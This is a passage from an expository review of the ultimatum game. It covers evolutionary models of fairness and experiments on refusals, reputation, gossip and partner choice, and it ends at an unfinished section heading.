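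In Akdeniz and van Veelen's own version of the model, proposers see the responder's minimum with a fixed probability. Each player has a normal offer *p*, a minimum acceptable offer *q*, and a maximum they will offer to meet a minimum they can see. All three evolve separately through small mutations. Proposers can raise their offer to meet a higher minimum or lower it for a responder who would accept less. The sum of *p* and *q* can exceed 1.

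When proposers never see the responder's minimum, the model is the same as the corrected version of Rand and colleagues' model, and offers are low. As proposers see the minimum more often, responders demand more. Offers made without seeing the minimum also rise, because those proposers still risk refusal. Information about some responders therefore leads to better offers for all of them.

When proposers always see the minimum, responders instead take most of the pie and proposers accept what is left. An equal split is one point between these extremes, and the model does not explain why real societies should have the amount of information that produces it. Akdeniz and van Veelen think differences in how easily the two sides can commit would keep offers from exceeding half, but they did not model this.

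The model also doesn't cover how proposers get their information. Proposers want to know the minimum each responder will accept, and responders with high minimums want them to know. But responders with low minimums would rather hide them or pretend to be tougher. The amount of reliable information should therefore change as people become better at signalling, bluffing and detecting bluffs. The model leaves out proposers' reputations for stubbornness, too.

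Commitment fits the finding that people refuse fewer low offers from a computer than from a person. A reputation for refusing can make people offer more, but it cannot change an offer that a computer draws at random. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that commitment could also explain trust and cooperation in other games. Models that rely on mistakes harming one player less than the other cannot explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where mistakes harm both players equally.

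The case for commitment is still mostly an argument by elimination. The 2023 version of *Evolution and the ultimatum game* concludes that the observed minimum acceptable offers contradict models in which refusing brings no benefit. It concludes only that these offers do not rule out commitment, which may still not be the correct explanation.

### The range of other models

Stéphane Debove, Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André reviewed 36 theoretical models from the previous 30 years in *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* (2016). The models' explanations range from biological evolution to culture and individual learning. The three researchers sorted the models into six families and simulated five of the best-known ones to compare them. They found no consensus in the field, suspected that there was hardly even a debate, and thought that inconsistent terms and other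 conceptual problems were slowing its progress.

One type of model explains refusals by spite. A responder who refuses a low offer loses less than the proposer, and in a small population can end up better off relative to the others. Suppose there are *N* players and the responder refuses a share *s*. The responder loses *s*, while the proposer's loss of 1 − *s* lowers the average earnings of the other *N* − 1 players by (1 − *s*)/(*N* − 1). The responder gains relative to them only if *s* is below 1/*N*, which is 20% in a group of five but only 1% in a group of 100.

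Competition between groups is a less promising explanation. Rand and colleagues point out that a group whose members make and accept tiny offers earns as much in total as a fair group. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021), Akdeniz and van Veelen find that under ordinary selection without commitment, responders should evolve to accept every positive offer.

In *The Evolution of Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Hintze and Hertwig (2016) instead simulated players who could evolve the ability to tell relatives from strangers. They argue that the usual prediction of selfish play leaves out this distinction, which matters a great deal in evolution.

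Newer work offers no single explanation either. *A brief review on evolutionary game models for the emergence of fairness* (2025) groups recent models of the ultimatum and dictator games by mechanism. In some, players deal only with their neighbours in a network. Others depend on how roles are assigned, or on spite, empathy or the size of the stakes. The review gives particular attention to indirect reciprocity.

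Most of these models also start with a pie that nobody had to produce. Outside the laboratory, people often divide something they made together, and the person who contributed more may expect a larger share. An explanation that works only for equal splits would therefore miss a large part of what people mean by fairness. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, wrote that the evolutionary reason for rewarding people according to their contribution was still unknown, so they modelled people who produce a resource together and then divide it.

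## Experiments with repeated play and visible records

In models of commitment, refusing a low offer benefits the responder only if later proposers know about it. Experimenters can control whether a proposer sees the refusal, whether the next proposer sees a record of it, and whether the same two people meet again. If responders refuse partly to get better offers later, they should refuse more when more people will find out, and less as the session nears its end.

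### New opponents and no records

Under stranger matching without records, nobody can build a personal reputation, so any trend in refusals must come from experience with the game. Slonim and Roth found no systematic change over ten such rounds. But Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers and found that responders became more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones as they gained experience. These trends partly cancel out in the overall refusal rate, so a researcher who looked only at that rate could miss both.

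In Roth and Erev's learning model, by contrast, responders slowly come to accept low offers. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts no trend, because the payoffs from a given offer are the same in every round. Cooper and Dutcher also found that responders were less likely to accept an offer if the previous one had been larger. For example, a responder offered 3 units out of 10 is more likely to refuse after an offer of 5 than after an offer of 2. They concluded that models of reciprocity fit the data best. Perhaps responders learn what a normal offer is and see anything less as unkind.

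*The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) describes another result that learning alone cannot explain. In an earlier experiment, Abbink, Sadrieh and two colleagues told the responder, but not the proposer, whether a refusal would punish or reward the proposer. The responder's own payoffs were the same either way, so a learning model predicts the same number of refusals, but responders refused significantly more often when refusing would punish the proposer.

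Proposers also react to experience. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, had ten proposers play ten rounds, each time with a different responder. After a refusal, proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the pie. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, because refused offers tend to be unusually low and the next offer would often be closer to the proposer's average.

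A responder who refuses 2 units of a 10-unit pie loses those 2 units and never meets that proposer again. An increase in later offers of 7% of the pie is worth 0.7 units per round, which goes to other responders. The higher offers would have to last about three rounds for those responders' combined gain to match the refuser's loss.

### Hiding refusals from the proposer

Responders might still refuse low offers for each other's sake, to teach proposers as a group not to make them. Abbink and colleagues tested this by hiding the refusals. They recruited 192 students in Bonn and Jerusalem for a minigame in which the proposer chose between 5/5 and 8/2, and the responder could refuse only the 8/2 split. Each session had eight proposers and eight responders, and every pair met once over eight rounds.

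In the six "open" sessions, proposers immediately saw whether the responder had refused. In the six "covered" sessions, a proposer who chose 8/2 saw only a question mark, and learned their total earnings after the session. They could then work out how often responders had refused, but could no longer change their offers.

If responders refused only to teach, they would accept every offer in the covered sessions, where refusing could teach nobody anything. If they refused only because they disliked the outcome, they would refuse equally often in the covered and open sessions. They refused 22.5% of the 8/2 offers in the average covered session and 40.6% in the average open session, so more than half of the open-session refusal rate remained in the covered sessions.

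The difference between the covered and open sessions is less certain because refusal rates varied so much from session to session, from 6.5% to 31.3% in the covered sessions and from 10% to 80% in the open ones. The 1999 paper gives a p-value of 0.051 for the difference, while a later version, *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (2002), gives 0.090.

In the 2002 version, Abbink and colleagues also consider whether responders refused more in the open sessions because people may enjoy punishing someone who knows at once what they are being punished for. They tried to separate this motive from teaching by looking at how refusals changed over the rounds. Teaching proposers becomes less useful as the end approaches, but punishing them should be as enjoyable in the last round as in the first. In the open sessions, responders refused 39.8% of low offers in the first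 four rounds and 29.1% in the last four. In the covered sessions, the rate fell only from 24.2% to 21.4%. Abbink and colleagues concluded that responders had been building a reputation for toughness as a group.

However, much of the decline in the open sessions comes from a change in which sessions produced the low offers. In the sessions with the most refusals, proposers made fewer low offers later on, so those sessions had less effect on the overall refusal rate in the second half. If every session counts equally, the refusal rate fell from 43% to 38% in the open sessions and from 25% to 21% in the covered ones. These declines are almost the same size, so the trend is weak evidence that responders were trying to teach.

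Proposers learned from refusals, whatever the responders intended. They switched to the equal split in the next round 35 times out of 79 (44%) after a refusal, compared with 16 times out of 140 (11%) after an acceptance. Switching was more common after refusals in all six open sessions.

### What refusals and equal offers earned

The table shows what each side earned, calculated from the published data for these sessions and pooled across all 384 games of each kind. Its refusal rates differ from the session averages because sessions with many refusals had fewer low offers to refuse.

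| | Refusals hidden | Refusals visible |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offers | 50% | 36% |
| Low offers refused | 22% | 34% |
| Responder's average earnings per round | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Proposer's average earnings per round | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Proposer's average earnings from a low offer | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of all money lost through refusals | 11% | 22% |

Responders earned less when proposers could see their refusals. They refused more offers and received more low ones. Even in the first round, before any proposer had seen a refusal, 71% of proposers in the covered sessions offered an equal split, compared with 50% in the open sessions. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers who will see the result are tempted to try a low offer to see what happens. A proposer who will learn nothing from a low offer has more reason to take the certain 5.

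Responders also seem to have lost more by teaching proposers than they gained. A refusal cost the responder 2 units and made the proposer's next offer 33 percentage points more likely to be equal. If the next responder would otherwise have accepted 2, an equal offer was worth 3 units more, so the average gain was 0.33 × 3, or about 1 unit.

Some of the effect lasted longer. Proposers who had just offered an equal split repeated it 54% of the time, while those whose low offer had just succeeded switched to an equal split 11% of the time. The 33-point difference therefore shrank to about 43% of its size with each further round. Even in a session that never ended, it would add up to 33/(1 − 0.43), or about 58 points, which is worth 1.7 units to later responders, less than the 2 units the refusal cost. This rough calculation leaves out any low offers that proposers never made because they expected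 a refusal.

Across the six open sessions, responders earned the most, an average of 3.9 units per round, in the session with the highest refusal rate, 80%. They averaged 2.5 units in the session with a 10% refusal rate and the least, 2.0, in a session with a 40% rate. A responder who accepts every offer from proposers who never offer an equal split also earns 2.0.

In the 80% session, six of the eight proposers had already offered an equal split in the first round, so refusals cannot explain why offers started high. Refusals may have helped to keep them high, since equal offers rose from 66% in the first half of the session to 88% in the second.

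An equal split always earned the proposer 5 units. In every covered session, a low offer earned more on average, so a proposer who always offered half gave up about 1.2 units per round, or nearly 10 units over the session. In four of the six open sessions, responders refused low offers often enough that the equal split earned more on average, even though proposers could not gain a reputation for generosity. In the session where responders were toughest, a low offer earned an average of only 1.6 units.

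### Showing proposers the responder's record

When nobody keeps records, a responder who refuses an offer gives up that money, and other responders get the benefit. With a visible record, the responder who refused gets some of the benefit too. Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether responders would take advantage of this. Proposers and responders divided 10 units in each of ten rounds, always with a new partner. In one condition, proposers could see how the current responder had behaved in earlier rounds, and in the other they could not. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept in every round.

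Everyone played both with and without records. Responders who began without records had an average minimum of about 3 units. When records were introduced in the eleventh round, the average immediately rose to more than 4. Responders who began with records lowered their minimums as soon as the records disappeared. Of the 94 responders, 82% had a higher average minimum with records than without, and most of the others kept theirs about the same. The higher minimums forced proposers to raise their offers.

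Fehr and Fischbacher ran the conditions in both orders, so practice or boredom cannot explain the difference. Responders also changed their behavior too quickly to have discovered by trial and error that a tough record brings better offers, so they must have expected it.

For example, suppose proposers in a ten-round game offer 3 units to a responder who has accepted 3 before, and 4 to one who has refused it. A responder who refuses 3 in the first round loses 3 units but gains one extra unit in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 36 instead of 30. Refusing breaks even if three rounds remain afterward, and loses one unit overall if only two remain.

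The average minimums are not enough to determine whether the real responders earned more overall, because their earnings also depended on how many offers they refused. A responder whose minimum rises faster than proposers' offers could easily earn less.

Responders also made only modest use of their records. Their average minimum acceptable offer stayed below half, as one would expect if proposers find it hard to believe that anyone would refuse an equal split.

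### Meeting the same few people

Avrahami and colleagues studied a situation between these two, in which people changed opponents but kept meeting the same few. They put 128 students into groups of four proposers and four responders and paired them at random within each group for 100 rounds, so each person met each possible opponent 25 times on average. In each round, the proposer made an offer and the responder, without seeing it, stated the smallest amount they would accept. Both then saw both numbers.

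Offers averaged 4.97 units out of 10, and responders' minimum acceptable offers averaged 4.79. At the start, about 60% of players chose the equal split. This share rose over roughly the first 50 rounds and fell sharply at the end, mainly because responders lowered their minimums. Few proposers took advantage of this by offering less. Responders probably had their reputation in mind when they demanded more, since they lowered their demands just when it stopped mattering. But about a third of all players offered or demanded exactly half throughout, including in the last round.

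Avrahami and colleagues examined whether regret explains how players change their choices between rounds. A proposer regrets a refused offer because a higher one would have earned something, and regrets an accepted offer that was higher than it needed to be. A responder regrets refusing money, but may also regret showing a willingness to take less than the proposer offered. Among players who changed their choices, the correlation between regret in one round and the change in the next was about 0.5 for proposers and 0.3 for responders. Proposers have more to regret because they typically lose at least 5 units when an offer is refused, while responders lose less than 5.

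Some groups also saw the typical offer and minimum among the other pairs, but this made little difference. Everyone already saw their own opponent's exact minimum every round and had only four opponents to learn about.

Participants' average pay works out at about 4.84 units per round out of a possible 5, so refusals destroyed only about 3% of the money, compared with 22% in Abbink and colleagues' open sessions. The students had 100 rounds to reach an understanding instead of eight, and all had played the ultimatum game before. Proposers also saw exactly what they should have offered, while proposers in the open sessions saw only that someone had refused. A responder who taught a proposer to offer more had a one-in-four chance of meeting that proposer in the next round.

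### The same opponent throughout

Slembeck found in 1999 that pairs who always played each other were more competitive and had more refusals than people who changed opponents. Some players were "fair", as in earlier experiments, but a significant number were "tough". Slembeck argued that the fairness that researchers usually see depends partly on giving players new opponents each round, which prevents them from building reputations.

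The difference from Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment probably comes from who could gain a reputation. Their proposers saw the responder's record, but responders did not see the proposer's. A proposer therefore could not use one low offer to persuade the next responder to give in, so it made sense to offer what the responder seemed to require. When the same two people play repeatedly, the proposer can also hold out, which can lead to the costly conflicts that theories of two-sided reputation predict.

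In Avrahami and colleagues' groups, a proposer who wanted more than half would have had to keep making low offers until four responders gave in, while three other proposers might have been offering those responders half. That may be why the groups settled on equal splits even though their members met so often.

Slembeck's result needs to be replicated. Avrahami and colleagues wrote in a 2010 working paper that they knew of no other experiment in which the same two partners played the ultimatum game throughout. Without more such experiments, it is hard to tell how much of the conflict came from having a fixed opponent and how much from the particular people who took part.

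Experimenters can also let players commit in advance to refusing, so that they don't have to build a reputation by actually refusing offers. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) study such credible commitments experimentally in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. They credit Thomas Schelling with first explaining, in 1956, how giving up the freedom to accept can force an opponent to concede.

### When the proposer had no choice

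Güney and Newell combined repeated meetings with public records. They put 192 students in groups of two proposers and two responders. Each responder played two rounds with one proposer and then two with the other. Both players learned the result after each round, and the whole group heard the results before the players changed partners. The players did not know in advance how many rounds there would be or when they would change partners.

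Each round used a different one of the four minigames from Güney and Newell's anonymous one-shot experiment. The table compares how often responders refused 8/2 in the two experiments. The last two columns show averages of their figures for the two rounds between new partners and the two between partners who had already met.

| Alternative to 8/2 | One-shot | Repeated, all rounds | First round with a partner | Second round with a partner |
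|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 52% | 48% | 56% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 38% | 52% | 25% |
| None | 14% | 49% | 68% | 29% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 23% | 21% | 25% |

Güney and Newell found that repetition significantly changed refusals only in the game where the proposer had no choice, raising them from 14% to 49%. They had expected it to increase refusals when the proposer could have offered 5/5, because a tough reputation would be useful, and to reduce them when the alternative was 10/0, because responders could reward a kind choice, but neither happened. They concluded that reputation matters only when considerations of fairness are weak, particularly when the offer reveals nothing about the proposer's intentions.

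Responders may refuse an offer that the proposer could not avoid in order to look tough, since the refusal makes little sense as punishment. It shows the proposer that this responder will turn down 2 units even when nobody is to blame. The timing fits this explanation, because responders refused more than twice as often in the first round with a partner as in the second. The same pattern appears in the game where the alternative was 2/8, although there the proposer had a choice and a good excuse for not taking the smaller share. So reputation may affect refusals whenever the proposer is hard to blame, and not only when the proposer had no choice.

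These results conflict less with Fehr and Fischbacher's than they seem to. A responder whose minimum acceptable offer rises from 3 to 4 units when records are visible refuses an offer of 2 either way, so a minigame where the only low offer is 2 would not detect the change. It can detect only responders who switch from accepting 2 to refusing it, and most responders may already have been refusing it when the alternative was 5/5.

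The comparison has other weaknesses. The one-shot and repeated games had different participants. A computer secretly made the offers in the one-shot games, whereas the repeated games were between real people who were not anonymous. Only about 24 responders played each minigame in each round, so the round-by-round pattern could change in a larger experiment.

### Gossip about the proposer

The experiments so far have mostly put the responder's reputation at stake. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2019), Wu, Balliet and colleagues gave proposers a reason to care about their own reputation. They put 240 students into groups of three. Person A first divided 100 units with Person B, in either a dictator game or an ultimatum game. Person C then decided how much of another 100 units to send to Person A. The experimenters tripled this amount, and A chose how much to send back.

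Half of the groups knew from the start that B's opinion of A would appear on C's screen before C decided. B rated how trustworthy, friendly, considerate and generous A had been, but C never learned the actual division. When gossip was possible, A gave B an average of 53 units, compared with 43 when it was not. The increase did not differ significantly between the two games.

The threat of refusal had a less certain effect. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered 52 units on average and dictators gave 45, a difference that was not statistically significant. With offers this high, only one of 40 responders refused. Each of the four conditions had only 20 groups, and the researchers did not assign groups to conditions at random, so small differences between the games deserve little weight.

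Fehr and Fischbacher describe a similar effect in an experiment on helping, where helping cost the helper less than it benefited the recipient. People helped 37% of the time when they could not gain a reputation and 74% of the time when they could. In both experiments, people were more generous when someone who would matter to them later would learn what they had done.

It is harder to say whether A gained by being generous. On average, C sent A about 66 units when there was gossip and 70 when there was not, so the extra 10 units that A gave away did not increase C's trust overall. But these averages do not compare generous individuals with stingy ones. B rated more generous people more favourably, so a stingy A might have received much less from C than a generous one did.

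The two games also had different effects on trust. Without gossip, C sent more to proposers from the ultimatum game than to dictators (79 units against 62), but with gossip, C sent them less (58 against 74). Perhaps C gave proposers less credit for a good rating because they might have been generous only to avoid a refusal. That caution would have been justified, since with gossip, proposers returned 23% of what they received, while dictators returned 39%. Without gossip, both groups returned 33%.

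Person C could respond to a bad rating by sending less but could not look for a different Person A, so a proposer with a poor reputation risked only a smaller transfer.

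## When partners can be chosen: models and experiments

Outside the laboratory, people can often leave a stingy proposer for a more generous one, so the stingy proposer may lose the whole deal. A reputation for generosity can therefore benefit a proposer. This effect is separate from that of a responder's reputation for refusing low offers, which can raise offers even when nobody chooses a partner.

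Suppose a pair divides 10 units in each round. One proposer keeps 8 units, but people avoid him, so he finds a partner in only half the rounds. Another keeps 5.5 units and always finds a partner. Over ten rounds, the first earns 5 × 8 = 40 units and the second earns 10 × 5.5 = 55. The first proposer would need a partner in about 69% of the rounds to earn as much as the second.

More generally, a proposer who offers a share *s* and finds a partner with probability *M*(*s*) earns on average

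(1 − *s*) × *M*(*s*).

This has the same form as the earlier calculation of the most profitable offer, except that the chance of finding a partner replaces the chance of acceptance. If proposers who offer 30% nearly always find partners, offering 45% wastes money. If every responder goes to the highest bidder, a proposer may have to offer far more than half. So partner choice can make generous offers profitable, but it doesn't by itself explain an equal split.

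### Competition favours the scarce side

Besides the bargaining game, Roth and colleagues' four-city study included a market in which several proposers, usually nine, made offers to one responder. The responder could accept or refuse the highest offer, and the other proposers earned nothing. Within a few rounds, the responder was getting nearly all the money in all four cities.

The proposers were in effect bidding at an auction. If the pie is 10 units, a proposer who offers 5 gets nothing when someone else offers 6, but would earn 3.9 by offering 6.1. Each proposer therefore gains by outbidding the others, and the bids rise until the winner keeps almost nothing. Disliking unequal splits doesn't help a proposer, because a rival will make the high offer anyway.

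Competition among responders has the opposite effect. Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Ernst Fehr reported in 2009 that when several responders competed for one proposer's offer, offers fell and responders refused less.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. A student who is the only responder refuses an offer of 20% about half the time. If five responders each independently refused half the time, all five would refuse about 3% of the time. A proposer who offered 20% would then earn about 78% of the pie on average, instead of 40% with one responder. Each responder would also have less reason to refuse, since a refusal hurts the proposer only if the other four also refuse, which would happen about 6% of the time.

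These markets produced very unequal splits, with the larger share going to whichever side had fewer people. The participants may still have cared about fairness as much as other ultimatum game players.

### Outside options and the equal split

In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard proposed how partner choice could produce equality. Their argument depends on the responder's outside option, what the responder can get elsewhere if the players make no deal. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) summarises and extends their argument.

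Suppose people meet new partners all the time, and chance decides which of the two proposes. If the usual offer is *s*, a person's next deal will bring 1 − *s* as proposer or *s* as responder, with equal probability. The average is

½(1 − *s*) + ½*s* = ½,

whatever the usual offer is. In a population where everyone offers 30%, a responder who can find a new partner at no cost should therefore turn down 30%, because the next deal is worth 50% on average. Proposers who want a deal have to offer more, and this continues until they offer half.

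If finding someone else takes time or effort, the next deal is worth less. Let *d* be the value of a unit in the next deal compared with a unit now. The responder then accepts anything from *d*/2 upwards, so a selfish proposer offers *d*/2. The offer is 45% if *d* is 0.9 and 25% if *d* is 0.5. If a responder who walks away never finds another partner, the game is the ordinary ultimatum game and the offer is zero.

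The result also requires people to change roles. Someone who will always be a responder can expect only another offer of *s*, which is worth *ds* today, so this person would accept slightly less than *s* now. If all responders are in this position, proposers can keep lowering their offers to the smallest possible amount. Being free to leave does not help permanent responders, because the next proposer will make the same low offer.

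In this argument, the responder turns down a low offer because doing so brings more money on average. The argument doesn't require anyone to be angry, care about fairness or have a reputation for toughness. It therefore explains well how fair offers could become normal among people who can easily go elsewhere, but it does not directly explain why someone in a laboratory refuses an offer of 20% when the alternative is nothing.

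In 2015, Debove, André and Baumard tested the role of outside options with a behavioral experiment, simulations and a mathematical model. They started from the puzzle that people who compete for partners become either too generous or too selfish for an equal split. All three methods supported the idea that partner choice leads to fairness only when people have equal outside options. This fits the two kinds of market, where outside options were unequal because only the people on one side could easily be replaced.

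Equal splits may have other advantages too. *A norm about harvest division* (2025), a study of farmers who work together and split the harvest equally between households, accepts that equal division is the only stable bargain when roles can reverse. It adds that an equal split is an obvious choice for people who have no rule yet, and that it leaves less room for disputes about who contributed what. The study found that the farmers kept their rule because they wanted to follow tradition, not because of social policing. People may therefore keep a rule for quite different reasons from those that first made it spread.

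### Strong and weak partners

In real life, chance does not usually decide who gets to propose. A stronger or more powerful person may be able to dictate terms to most of the people they meet, and so has better outside options. One would expect such people to get more than half.

Debove and colleagues examined this by simulating a population of strong and weak individuals. In the version most favourable to the strong, a strong individual always proposed when paired with a weak one. Two individuals of equal strength were equally likely to propose. Offers and minimum acceptable offers could depend on both partners' strength, and they evolved over thousands of generations.

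At first, strong individuals offered weak ones nothing. These offers rose to nearly half when new partners were easy to find and partnerships lasted a long time, but stayed very low when finding a partner took a long time and partnerships were short. When partners were easy to find, the splits remained nearly equal even if only 5% of the population was weak, or if the population had only 50 members.

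The reason is that weak individuals can wait for each other. Let *x* be the share of weak individuals in a large population and *G* a weak individual's average earnings from a deal. With probability *x* the partner is also weak, and the deal is worth ½ on average. Otherwise the partner is strong and offers just enough to stop the weak individual from leaving, which is *dG*. So

*G* = *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*dG*,

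and the strong individual's offer is

*dG* = *dx* / (2[1 − (1 − *x*)*d*]).

As *d* approaches 1, the offer approaches half for any *x* above zero. How close it gets depends heavily on how much a player loses by moving on, as the next table shows.

| Value of the next deal (*d*) | Offer to a weak partner if half the population is weak | Offer to a weak partner if 5% are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49% | 42% |
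| 0.9 | 41% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% |

Debove and colleagues conclude that strength hardly matters where partner choice is possible, which is true when changing partners causes almost no loss. But if weak individuals are rare, a loss of just 10% from each change lowers the offer from half to 16%, because a weak individual would have to go through many strong partners before meeting another weak one.

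The model also assumes that the strong can dictate the terms of a deal but cannot force anyone to accept it or stop two weak individuals from working together. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness could not evolve if the strong had these powers, but they argue that guarding partners would take up most of a strong individual's time. That seems plausible for a lone bully but less so for a landlord, an employer with no local competitors or a group of allies.

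Two weak individuals in the model also produce as much as any other pair. In many other species, a strong partner brings food or protection that two weak animals could not get on their own. Debove and colleagues speculate that this difference helps explain why equal sharing is more common among humans.

### When one partner contributes more

If outside options determine the split, someone who produces more should be able to demand more. In their 2017 paper on rewards for contribution, Debove and colleagues simulated 500 individuals who produced 1 or 2 units of a resource per unit of time. One member of each pair decided the division, and the other knew the decider's usual terms and could leave.

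Everyone began by giving nothing and accepting anything. After thousands of generations in which new partners were easy to find, a highly productive individual received 66% of the resource from a less productive partner, exactly in proportion to their contributions. A less productive individual received 33% from a more productive one, and equally productive partners gave each other 50%. When changing partners was hard, the partner who divided the resource kept most of it, even if the other had produced more.

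These shares match what each person could get from someone like themselves. Two highly productive people make 4 units together and get 2 each, so either of them will want 2 of the 3 units, or two-thirds, made with a less productive partner. The less productive partner gets the remaining unit, which is also what they could get with someone similar.

Debove and colleagues found the same pattern when productivity could take any value between 1 and 2 and simple neural networks chose the divisions. The model also predicts that fairness within pairs will leave some people much better off than others.

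### Whom people choose

In all these models, people pick the partner who will earn them the most. Real people may care about a partner's fairness for other reasons. The most profitable partner is also not always the fairest, because twenty percent of a large sum can exceed half of a small one.

Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, ran an online experiment with 788 people. Some played the dictator game with either $2.50 ("rich") or $0.50 ("poor") and could give another person 50% ("fair") or 20% ("stingy") of it. Other participants saw what two dictators had done and chose which of them to receive money from in a second game, or said they had no preference. They knew there was either a 10% or a 50% chance that rich dictators would become poor and poor ones rich.

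| Dictators to choose from | 10% chance of change: chose rich | 10% chance: chose poor | 50% chance of change: chose rich | 50% chance: chose poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and fair, poor and fair | 79% | 9% | 33% | 21% |
| Rich and stingy, poor and stingy | 72% | 14% | 29% | 24% |
| Rich and fair, poor and stingy | 90% | 2% | 75% | 6% |
| Rich and stingy, poor and fair | 37% | 49% | 12% | 74% |

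When the dictators were equally fair, people usually preferred the rich one if wealth was stable, and nearly half had no preference if it wasn't. Both responses make financial sense. In the choice between a rich, stingy dictator and a poor, fair one, the stingy one would give $0.50 and the fair one $0.25 if their wealth stayed the same. If their wealth switched, the stingy one would give $0.10 and the fair one $1.25.

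With a 50% chance of a switch, the fair dictator was worth $0.75 on average and the stingy one $0.30. Of the people who expressed a preference, 86% chose the fair one. With a 10% chance, the stingy dictator was worth more, $0.46 against $0.35, but 57% still chose the fair one. Someone who wanted only money should have chosen the fair dictator only when the chance of a switch was above about 18%.

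Many people chose a partner who would probably pay them less, but the 57% is not significantly different from an even split, so it does not show that most people would pay for fairness. Raihani and Barclay suggest that these people may have wanted to punish the stingy dictator, since nobody had told them that the dictators would play again whether or not they were chosen. Their choice cost them only about 11 cents, however.

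Choosers could reasonably treat past fairness as a guide to future fairness. About nine in ten dictators gave the same percentage in both games, although they did not know that anyone was choosing partners based on what they gave in the first.

The preference for fair partners weakens when partners differ greatly in other ways. PsyPost's *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones unless wealth is highly unequal* reports on a newer American study in which people paid more attention to whichever trait varied more among the possible partners. The choices were hypothetical, and the richest partners had up to $280 to divide. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* describes a similar limit. People seem to weigh a partner's fairness against how much the partner has to offer, as the models assume, even if they sometimes give fairness more weight than its payoff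 justifies.

People may also be generous to attract a good partner. Eisenbruch, Grillot and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of partner choice heuristics in a one-shot bargaining game*, showed 99 men photographs of 83 male students who had already played the ultimatum game. For each face, the men stated how much of $10 they would offer and the smallest offer they would accept, and a die roll determined whether one of these decisions would count for real money. The researchers subtracted the average minimum from the average offer to measure how generously the men treated each face.

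If the men divided the money as they would in a fight over resources, they should have been most generous to those who looked dangerous. If they treated the game as a chance to gain a useful partner, they should have favoured men who looked healthy and productive. Generosity correlated more strongly with how healthy a man's face looked (0.79) and how productive other students thought he would be at tasks such as finding food on a desert island (0.70) than with how dangerous he looked (0.24).

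The men lowered their own earnings by favouring valuable-looking partners, although the game gave them no way of seeing those partners again. Eisenbruch and colleagues interpret this generosity as an attempt to start a longer relationship. However, the ratings overlapped so much that it is hard to tell which trait mattered. Attractiveness and social status ratings, for instance, had a correlation of 0.95. The high correlations also come from averages over many men, so any one man's choices would be much harder to predict.

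### Does generosity repay its cost?

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, argue that people who can choose each other may compete to be the most generous, because public generosity can bring better access to cooperative partners and more cooperation from them. In their experiment, people gave more when an observer could choose a partner based on what they did. A generous person may still lose money overall, even with more partners.

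In 2010, Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts tested whether such generosity benefited the giver. Participants first played a public goods game, in which each person can contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. They then saw what the others had contributed and chose partners for a second cooperative game, played in pairs. People who had contributed more were more popular as partners and played more of the paired games. They gained more from partner choice than their earlier contributions had cost them.

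This is the same mechanism as in the example of the proposer who keeps 55% and always finds a partner. The experiment made it easy to profit from generosity, because everyone could see the contributions and a lucrative second game followed immediately.

A good reputation can also be profitable when it is undeserved. In *Choosing a Partner for Social Exchange* (2016), people chose whom to trust with money after learning who had given to charity. They chose donors significantly more often, which changed donors' earnings relative to others'. But the donors were not significantly more trustworthy. If people learned this from experience, they would have less reason to prefer donors, and giving to charity would be less profitable.

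The example with 8 and 5.5 units shows how often people must recognise a stingy proposer for generosity to earn more. Suppose he finds a partner half the time when people recognise him and always when they don't. If they recognise him with probability *v*, he earns 8(1 − *v*/2) units on average, which is more than the generous proposer's 5.5 whenever *v* is below 62.5%. In this example, a record that people see only half the time is not enough to make generosity worthwhile.

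The difficulty of finding another partner matters just as much. A responder who rejects the stingy proposer's 2 units may later get 4.5 from the generous one, but the delay multiplies the value of that later deal by *d*. If *d* is below about 0.44, the 4.5 units are worth less than 2 units now, so the responder should accept the stingy offer. The responder should also accept if delay doesn't reduce the deal's value but the chance of finding the generous proposer free is below about 44%. When other partners are this hard to find, the stingy proposer doesn't lose any, even if everyone knows how stingy they are.

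To be chosen as partners, people must also have something to offer. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, put 336 people into groups of eight for a repeated public goods game. Some had more money than others, and some people's contributions produced more. They found that partner choice could increase inequality. Someone who is willing to cooperate but has little to contribute may be a less attractive partner than a richer person who gives a smaller share of what they have.

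Unequal outside options may also affect what people regard as fair. Deb (2025) argues in *The Psychology of Inequality* that differences in what men and women could expect if their household broke up help explain why women in many societies do most of the unpaid housework, and why many of them consider this just. Partners in a household cannot easily replace each other and do not swap roles at random, so André and Baumard's argument gives no reason to expect them to divide the work equally.

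## Are refusals in one-shot games a habit from repeated life?

People have good reason to turn down a bad deal when they can find another partner, or when future partners will hear about it. An anonymous one-shot game removes those reasons, yet many people still refuse low offers. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (2016) gives a similar everyday example: many travellers tip a waiter in a country they never plan to visit again.

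One explanation for refusals in one-shot games is that people are misapplying a habit. They evolved or learned to bargain where most dealings were repeated and observed, so refusing a poor share often brought better treatment later. They still refuse in the laboratory, where refusing gains them nothing. Fehr and Henrich call this the maladaptation account and reject it. They argue that people can tell the two settings apart and refuse anyway, which makes the refusals strong reciprocity. The economist Herbert Gintis agrees.

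### Do people tell the settings apart?

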